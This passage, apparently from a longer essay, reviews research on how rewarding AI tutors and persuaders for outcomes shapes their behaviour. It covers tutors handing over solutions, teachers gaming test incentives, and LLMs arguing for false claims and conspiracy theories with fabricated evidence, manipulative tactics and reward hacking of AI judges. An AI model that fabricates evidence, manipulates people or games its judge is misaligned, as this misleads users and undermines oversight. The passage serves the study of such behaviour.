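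A tutor can also be too careful about revealing solutions. LearnLM 2.0, a specialised tutoring model from Google, revealed the solution in only 0.9% of conversations, but the student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 points. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues asked 27 experienced maths educators to pick out moments in real tutoring sessions when the tutor should have made the task easier or more demanding. The educators identified 738 moments when it should have been easier and 260 when it should have been more demanding. Making a task easier can include showing a worked example, so a rule against ever supplying solutions would sometimes forbid what an experienced teacher would do.

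### Hiding the tutor's words from the test

A defender of test scores could object that the 2025 experiment used a poor test, since schools don't let students see the teacher's solution during an exam.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built a better one. After the conversation, the student model attempts a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can see its own messages, but the tutor's are blanked out, so what the tutor said can help only if the student put it into its own words or at least wrote it down. This resembles a path-specific objective, except that it blocks a route to the score instead of protecting a belief.

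The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves. A student who goes from solving a problem 40% of the time to 55% has made up 15 of the 60 missing points, a gain of 0.25. A judge model also checks that the tutor is factually correct and that it doesn't hand over the solution. If the tutor fails either check, it receives a fixed penalty however well the student does.

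One might expect the new test to make the second check unnecessary, since a stated answer is now useless. Macina and colleagues expected less of it, and trained a small tutor with and without the checks to find out. With them, the student's gain was 0.25 and the tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. Without them, the gain was 0.23 and the tutor handed over the solution in 61%. (They trained each version only once, so the small difference in gains may mean nothing.)

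The simulated student improved about as much when it copied a solution as when it worked one out, presumably because the copied solution stayed in its own messages. Giving the solution away no longer raised the reward but didn't lower the reward either, and in their words "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Teaching and telling earned nearly the same reward, much like the helpful and manipulative policies in Ward and colleagues' recommender. Changing the causal route to the reward didn't make teaching clearly more rewarding, so the designers again had to state which kind of tutoring they wanted.

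Macina and colleagues also retested a tutor from the 2025 project and found that it handed over solutions in 83% of conversations, compared with 5.4% in the earlier table. The model it started from did so in 93%, compared with 29.3% in the original experiment. The problems, the judge and other details had changed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough that the 5.4% should probably not be treated as a fixed property of the tutor. It depends on what the judge counts as giving away the solution.

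The behavior of the largest new tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, looks much more like teaching than that of the 2025 tutor without a penalty. The new tutor's reward did not name any teaching technique. After training, the share of its moves that asked students to justify their reasoning rose from 9% to 22%, and the share that asked guiding questions rose from 23% to 41%. The share that supplied answers fell from 16% to 2%, a change the checks directly encouraged.

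After training, the tutor stopped asking students to work on anything independently altogether. The benefits of independent work appear over many problems, but each training conversation covered only one.

### Why paying for one task takes effort from others

Economists have a general explanation for losses like this. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi-Task Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. One of their illustrations is the controversy over paying teachers according to test scores. If time and attention spent on one part leave less for another, a bonus for the measured part discourages work on the unmeasured part, because an hour spent on the unmeasured part is an hour not spent earning the bonus.

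Suppose a teacher is willing to work ten hours a week and doesn't mind whether she spends them drilling or explaining. An hour of drilling adds 2 points to the class's exam result. An hour of explaining adds 1 point and some understanding that the exam doesn't measure. On a fixed salary, she divides her time equally, as the school has asked, and the result rises by 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15 points. If the school then pays her a bonus for each point, she drills for all ten hours and the result rises by 20 points.

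The bonus has added 5 exam points but taken away five hours of explaining. If the extra understanding from an hour of explaining is worth more to the school than one exam point, the school would have done better without the bonus. A bonus of any size would have led her to drill more, because she had no preference between explaining and drilling.

This is how Holmström and Milgrom can explain why some employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their employees respond strongly to incentives. MIT Sloan reports that in his Nobel lecture, Holmström recommended weaker incentives where some tasks are easier to measure than others, and again used teachers as an example.

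The harm may not show up in the scores. Education Next gives the example of a testing programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. The scores will still track real differences in achievement, because all the schools have wasted the same three weeks. Checking whether high-scoring students know more than low-scoring ones would therefore not reveal the wasted time.

An AI tutor doesn't tire as a teacher does, but its conversations have a limited length, and a message that sets independent work can't also ask a guiding question. The account therefore carries over fairly well. The 2025 tutor was measured on one task without the penalty and on two with it. The 2026 version still didn't measure independent work, and the tutor stopped setting it during training.

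### Teachers in Kenya and Chicago

Human teachers have responded to score incentives in similar ways. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) analysed a randomised trial in 100 rural Kenyan primary schools, half of which offered teachers rewards for their students' test scores. The scoring formula penalised teachers for students who missed the exam.

Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the rewards, but not on other exams. The dropout rate didn't change, but more enrolled students took the exam, which the formula rewarded. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but they held more test-preparation sessions. According to the research centre J-PAL, schools in the programme were 4.2 percentage points more likely than the others to hold such sessions in the first year and 7.4 points more likely in the second.

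The students did not keep their gains after the programme ended. Glewwe and colleagues consider this consistent with teachers having focused on "manipulating short-run scores". The phrase refers to manipulating scores, and nothing in the trial suggests that the teachers manipulated their students in the ordinary sense. A child who learns how to approach multiple-choice questions has learned a real but rather narrow skill.

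Some teachers in Chicago went further and cheated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and rose very little, or fell, the next, and whose answers showed suspicious patterns, such as identical blocks from different students. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary school classes each year.

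In 1996, the city began to put schools with low reading scores on probation and to hold back students in some grades who missed a minimum score. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving students, but not in classes with average or better ones. It was also less common where many of the students' scores didn't count in the official results.

Jacob and Levitt found that students in classes suspected of cheating lost most of their gains the following year. In other classes with large gains, students kept more than half. So some teachers had raised scores by a similar amount with more lasting results, but at the end of the first year no one could have told them from the cheats by scores alone.

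A cheating rate of at least 4–5% is high, but the method found no cheating in a large majority of classes. Chicago's teachers had reasons to be honest besides the risk of getting caught, and a system guided only by its reward may lack them. The experiment without a penalty comes closest to testing that situation, and its rate of giveaways was about 90%.

The cheating shows something odd about the incentive-based criterion. Suppose the tutor in the ten-student model could alter the answer sheets. It would then earn 1 from every student, whatever they believed, and altering the sheets would be its only optimal policy. Changing the students' beliefs would no longer affect its reward, so it would have no instrumental control incentive on them. The criterion would therefore class the honest tutor as a manipulator of its students and clear the fraudulent one. (The fraudulent tutor might still manipulate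 the school, if the diagram included what the school believed.)

Giving away answers and cramming do raise scores by changing what the student knows, but few people would call either of them manipulation. The evidence from Zurich, Kenya and Chicago supports a warning that rewarding test scores without other safeguards encourages shortcuts. The criterion, however, picks out changes to beliefs, so it covers honest teaching but misses the worst shortcut, which leaves the student's beliefs unchanged.

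### Students who practise with AI and take the exam alone

Real students seem to learn less by copying answers than by thinking, so rewarding tutors for exam scores gives them some reason not to give answers away. Simulated students may learn just as much by copying.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in maths lessons at a Turkish high school. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took a test on their own. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions.

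KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the main results, relative to students who practised without AI:

| Practice with | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Neither chatbot was rewarded for scores, so the trial doesn't show what such a reward would produce. It does show that the choice of which score to reward matters. A system rewarded for correct answers during practice could score well by behaving like either chatbot, even though the ordinary one harmed learning and the other had no clear benefit. Rewarding scores on the later test would at least discourage behavior like the ordinary chatbot's.

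Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch". According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. Asking students whether a tutor has helped them is therefore a weak substitute for testing them.

*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports an online experiment with 274 participants, in which people who received hints written by ChatGPT learned more than people who received no hints. Hints written by human tutors did not produce a statistically significant gain over no hints, but the two kinds of hint also did not differ significantly from each other.

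A much longer trial is closer to the tutor's case. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. For half of them, a reinforcement learning system chose the difficulty of the next practice problem, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The students took the final exam in person, on paper and without AI.

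Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others. Beginners gained about 0.22 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with the adaptive sequence solved about as many problems as the others, but they seem to have spent more time and made more attempts on them.

The system that produced this result was rewarded for matching difficulty to the student's current skill, not for raising exam scores. It earned 1 point for choosing the right level of difficulty out of four, and lost a quarter of a point for each level it was off. Chung and colleagues set the right level for each degree of skill by hand, using teaching expertise and data from a pilot study. They had considered rewarding mastery directly, but thought that would miss whether students were engaged and suitably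 challenged.

The system could have earned the maximum reward by continuing to set easy problems for a student who never improved. It had much less to gain from changing students' minds than the tutor does, yet its students still learned more. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a score incentive would do, but it suggests that a designer who knows something about teaching can get better exam results without rewarding the system for them.

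The linear algebra scheduler is unusual because its reward included real learners' results on a later test. Most tutors in the literature lack such evidence. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured whether people learned. One study tested whether they could apply what they had learned to new material or still remembered it later. The paper answers its title's question with a "conditional yes", since the benefit depends on how the tutor teaches, whether students engage with it and how researchers measure learning.

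### Tests that would separate teaching from its substitutes

A direct test would compare tutors trained only on real students' exam scores with tutors trained to teach in ways that experienced teachers approve of. Researchers would randomly assign students to the two kinds of tutor and keep tracking them after the exam. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe a delayed test of transfer as the true measure of learning, though they trained on an immediate one.

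A delayed test helps distinguish cramming from understanding, because students who only crammed should lose more of their lead after a month or a term than students who understood the material. If the Kenyan study had stopped at the end of the programme, it would have recorded higher scores on the rewarded exams and no sign that the gains would disappear.

Testing students on new problems would expose a tutor that had handed over answers, provided that students couldn't solve them by swapping different numbers into a copied solution. The 2026 experiment used close variants of the original problem, which its simulated student could solve after copying a solution. A student who has learned to add one half and one third could instead be asked how full a tank is after two pipes have each filled a different fraction of it.

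Neither test would detect a tutor that teaches a rhyme. A good rhyme is easy to remember and works on new sums, so the tutor's students might do very well on both. They would struggle if asked why the method works, or if asked to find the mistake in an unfamiliar solution. The second question is probably better, since a tutor could also get students to memorise an explanation.

If students of the score-trained tutors did as well as other students on all of these measures, that would be good evidence that a score incentive can lead to teaching when students are real and the exam is sound. If they did well only on the exam, designers would have reason to treat the incentive as a warning sign, even if they rejected incentive-based definitions of manipulation.

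Rewarding the better tests as well should help, but by Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning the tutor would then neglect whatever those tests didn't measure, perhaps a student's confidence or willingness to work alone. Researchers would need to keep some measures out of the reward to find out what the tutor had stopped doing.

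## Whether arguing for true and false claims differs in practice

The antibiotics example assumes that the honest advocate and the dishonest persuader succeed equally often. In practice, false claims might convince fewer people or require different methods, or people might stop believing them after learning more. If any of these differences exists, a formal test could measure it.

Most experiments on this question tell a language model which side to argue, rather than training it with a reward for convincing people. They are therefore better evidence about how honest persuaders compare with dishonest ones that have the same goal than about what a model would learn from such a reward.

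### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that resembles the case of the assistant whose company rewards it for a true claim on Monday and a false one on Tuesday. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the assigned answer, whether or not it was right.

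The table shows the percentage of right answers. The row for DeepSeek v3, another language model, comes from a follow-up experiment with partly different questions.

| Persuader | Quiz-takers working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other participants | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

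Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points when arguing for true answers and lowered it by the same amount when arguing for false ones. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1. A persuader rewarded when people choose the assigned answer therefore had about as much to gain from a false answer as from a true one, and one could not tell from the size of its incentive which it was arguing for.

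Claude's honest arguments were more effective than its dishonest ones relative to the number of answers each could change. People working alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, and honest arguments removed about 41% of those errors (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points). Dishonest arguments removed about 22% of the right answers (15.1 of 70.2 percentage points). But this difference may be due more to what the quiz-takers already knew than to the arguments. People who would have answered correctly often knew the answer, while many who would have answered wrongly were probably guessing. The advantage might disappear on a question that nobody knew anything about.

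A clearer difference emerged as the quiz went on. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers did not fall significantly. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues looked at quiz-takers who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, they chose the answers Claude was assigned to argue for 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Dishonesty reduced Claude's influence, but only because people knew enough to catch it. Someone who asks an assistant only about unfamiliar subjects is less likely to catch it.

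The experiment is less informative about methods, because its main analysis of language compared models with people rather than honest arguments with dishonest ones. Claude wrote about five times as many words as people did and used more absolute terms, such as "completely".

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories for at least two months. One explanation was that the model had the better evidence. If so, a model arguing for the theories should have been less persuasive.

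Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A language model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

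| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False statements among the arguments for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
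| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

In every row except the third, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. With that permission, the models were not consistently more persuasive on average when they argued for the true side. GPT-5.2 was the exception among the newer models. It usually refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

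Large shifts in belief were more common when the argument was against a theory, a difference not visible in the averages. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguing in favor of one. Honest arguments against a theory more often led people to abandon it, while dishonest arguments for one more often persuaded them that it might have some truth to it.

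The methods also differed. Standard GPT-4o could invent evidence whichever side it took, but 22.8% of its statements for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of those against them. This resembles the forger who cites genuine studies when a claim is true and fabricates them when it is false. It isn't clear that inventing evidence helped, though. Only three newer models followed the instructions, which is too few to establish a pattern, but Gemini's statements were false most often and raised belief the least, while Claude's were false least often and raised it the most.

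Telling GPT-4o to use only true arguments cut its success in promoting the theories by about two-thirds but left its success in opposing them roughly unchanged. The drop occurred partly because, in about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

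Some of the effect remained, however, because true statements can mislead, as when the man told his sister about real plane crashes. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate statements, arguing for a theory raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each statement would therefore catch much of the dishonest persuasion in these experiments, but not all of it.

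### What happens after a correction

If participants had heard arguments for a theory, Costello and colleagues told them, for ethical reasons, that the model might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then went through the conversation with them and rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, this debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the initial level.

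In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against a theory went through the same procedure. The correction reversed the effect of arguments for the theories but preserved the effect of arguments against them. This is the best evidence in these studies that honest and dishonest persuasion leave people in different states, even when the immediate change in belief is the same size. It also shows that an experiment can measure whether influence withstands scrutiny, a property the three-node model could not represent.

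People may have been responding partly to the skill of the model that delivered the correction, which was a capable persuader with the full transcript and an instruction to rebut false claims. They may also have rejected the first model's whole case after learning that it had misled them, which would explain why belief ended up lower than before. The test also works less well for arguments that mislead with true claims, because they contain few false claims to rebut.

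Arguments against the theories also had much more effect than arguments for them on what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After arguments against the theories, the proportion who would share a post in favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theories, each raised the proportion who would share a favourable post by fewer than nine points, and neither change was statistically significant. People may have been less ready to vouch for what the models had misled them into believing. But endorsing a conspiracy theory in public can be embarrassing however someone came to believe it, and the experiment can't separate these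 explanations.

Asking people what they thought of the model would have been a poor way to detect dishonesty. In the first two experiments, participants rated the model that argued for their theory as more informative and less adversarial than the model that argued against it, and thought its arguments were stronger. They considered the two models about equally unbiased.

### The number and accuracy of factual claims

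The factual claims that support a position on tax or immigration can be true or false, even though the position itself is usually neither. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, then checked about 467,000 of the models' claims.

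The models convinced more people when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more agreement. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

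The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

One part of the study comes close to rewarding the advocate for success. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one this model ranked highest, regardless of accuracy. With the open models, this increased the effect on opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

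Later experiments in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with listeners changing their opinions and feeling they had learned a lot.

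These findings complicate the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. In a typical conversation of about 15 minutes, the AI systems made about 37 checkable claims. Offering so many facts looks like rational persuasion, but few people could check them all. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. A definition of manipulation based on the content of each message would not count most of these claims as manipulative, but one based on whether the person could scrutinise them might.

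Opinions formed this way did not fade faster than opinions formed in slower conversations, even though the listener had thought less about the arguments. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. So how long an effect lasts is a weaker guide here than it was for cramming before an exam.

### Whether manipulative tactics work better

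In the Google DeepMind study whose definitions appeared earlier, Akbulut and colleagues varied the methods a model used to pursue the same kind of goal. They had 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation in the other.

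A second language model searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% of responses from the other version. Both versions influenced people's views on policy more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

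The results in other areas were mixed. With investments, the manipulative version strengthened existing preferences in more people, but it did not reverse more preferences or make people more likely to stake their bonus money on their choice. With supplements, it reversed more preferences than either the other version or the cards.

Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds in the intended direction, while those that disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations. The model may, for instance, have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also did not adjust the results for the number of comparisons.

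Gemini's two versions are a practical counterpart to the tutor and the flatterer. In the policy experiment, no one could have told the two versions apart from the outcomes alone, but a reader of the messages could have noticed the difference in tactics. That reader would have needed a list of tactics to look for. Akbulut and colleagues drew theirs from earlier work and finalized it after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The study did not vary whether the claims were true, so it separates methods from outcomes but does not compare honest conclusions with dishonest ones.

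### Refusing to mislead and being unable to

If manipulation required a different skill from honest persuasion, the models best at one would not necessarily be best at the other. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) offer evidence on this in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran them on the same fifteen language models. In most tests, another language model played the person to be persuaded.

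The main analysis used eight tests, after dropping one that gave unstable results. The models' rankings were only weakly similar from test to test, with an average correlation of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Rankings were fairly similar across the five tests of rational persuasion (0.56), which include defending an opinion on a social issue and talking someone into eating less meat. In the three tests of manipulation, the model tries to convince someone of a false fact, con someone out of money, or get someone to say a secret word without noticing. Rankings on these tests had almost no relationship to one another (0.03) or to rankings on the rational persuasion tests (0.06).

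This may not mean that manipulation is a different ability, because the more capable models often declined to manipulate, and a refusal scored the same as a failure. Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation, but it had refused every round of the secret-word game.

In the test with false facts, many refusals were indirect. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim it was supposed to support. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore rescored the models using only the paragraphs that supported the false claim. On this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. The test's average agreement with the other seven tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

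Among models willing to argue for a falsehood, those that do it well also tend to be good at honest persuasion. The correlation is modest (0.38), and models may have been more willing to support false claims that were easier to defend. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that misleading people takes a special skill that a test could look for. The models differed more clearly in whether they would argue for falsehoods at all, which is a difference in policy that an observer can see by asking the same model to argue for both true and false claims.

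The study also shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of persuasion apart. In one test, the model has to talk a reluctant person into a harmless request, and its instructions list fifteen manipulative strategies it may use. Dementaviciute and colleagues classed this test as rational persuasion. The gap between tests of the same kind and tests of different kinds was 0.40 with that classification and between 0.19 and 0.39 with the alternatives.

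### Adding an opponent

In all these experiments, people heard only one side. In a debate, two AI systems try to persuade a judge of opposing answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares this with a single AI consultant that argues for an assigned answer. The judges were people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, who decided whether claims about it were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly after a consultation, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultants also tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

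A judge who reaches the right answer has sided with the debater who defended it, so that debater won about 70% of the time. Both debaters still had the same incentive to change the judge's mind, but success now depended more on the truth. If two advocates had the same reward but one was assigned a true claim and the other a false one, their models would no longer match, because the false claim would be less likely to succeed. But we can't tell from the judges' accuracy how either debater argued, and the one with the true claim might have won by flattering the judge.

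Researchers comparing debaters often deliberately remove the difference between arguing for true and false claims. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), each debater argues both sides of a question and is scored on the average, since some answers may be easier to defend. This is a fair way to find the better debater, but it averages out any advantage from arguing for the true answer.

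*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that language models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs, and presents this as support for the view that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The finding concerns sincerity, which matters for defining deception, but a sincere debater can still be wrong. The paper also cites earlier work in which making debaters more persuasive helped weaker judges reach accurate conclusions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selecting persuasive replies reduced accuracy in conversations where nobody argued back.

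An opponent does not always help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed answers to coding and logic problems and another criticised them. The criticism improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position, and further rebuttals made no difference. On these problems, the critic seems to have helped mainly by giving the judge a better-informed second opinion.

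*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is closer to the advocate's situation because its models learn from an AI judge's verdicts. Such training can teach a model to persuade the judge that wrong answers are right. When the judge was deliberately weakened, its verdicts stayed accurate longest if an opponent replied to the model and the model then responded. Their accuracy fell faster with only the opponent's reply, and fastest with no opponent. Adding the model's response made the model trained with the weakened judge nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge without that response. In preliminary trials, adding the response did not improve results with the standard judge.

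These results may depend on who is judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave judges a prior belief about the topic and told persuaders to defend an assigned statement without ever conceding. People corrected their judgements through debate, but the weaker AI models did not. An opponent could therefore protect a person from a dishonest advocate but do little for a weak AI judge whose verdicts are used to train the next model.
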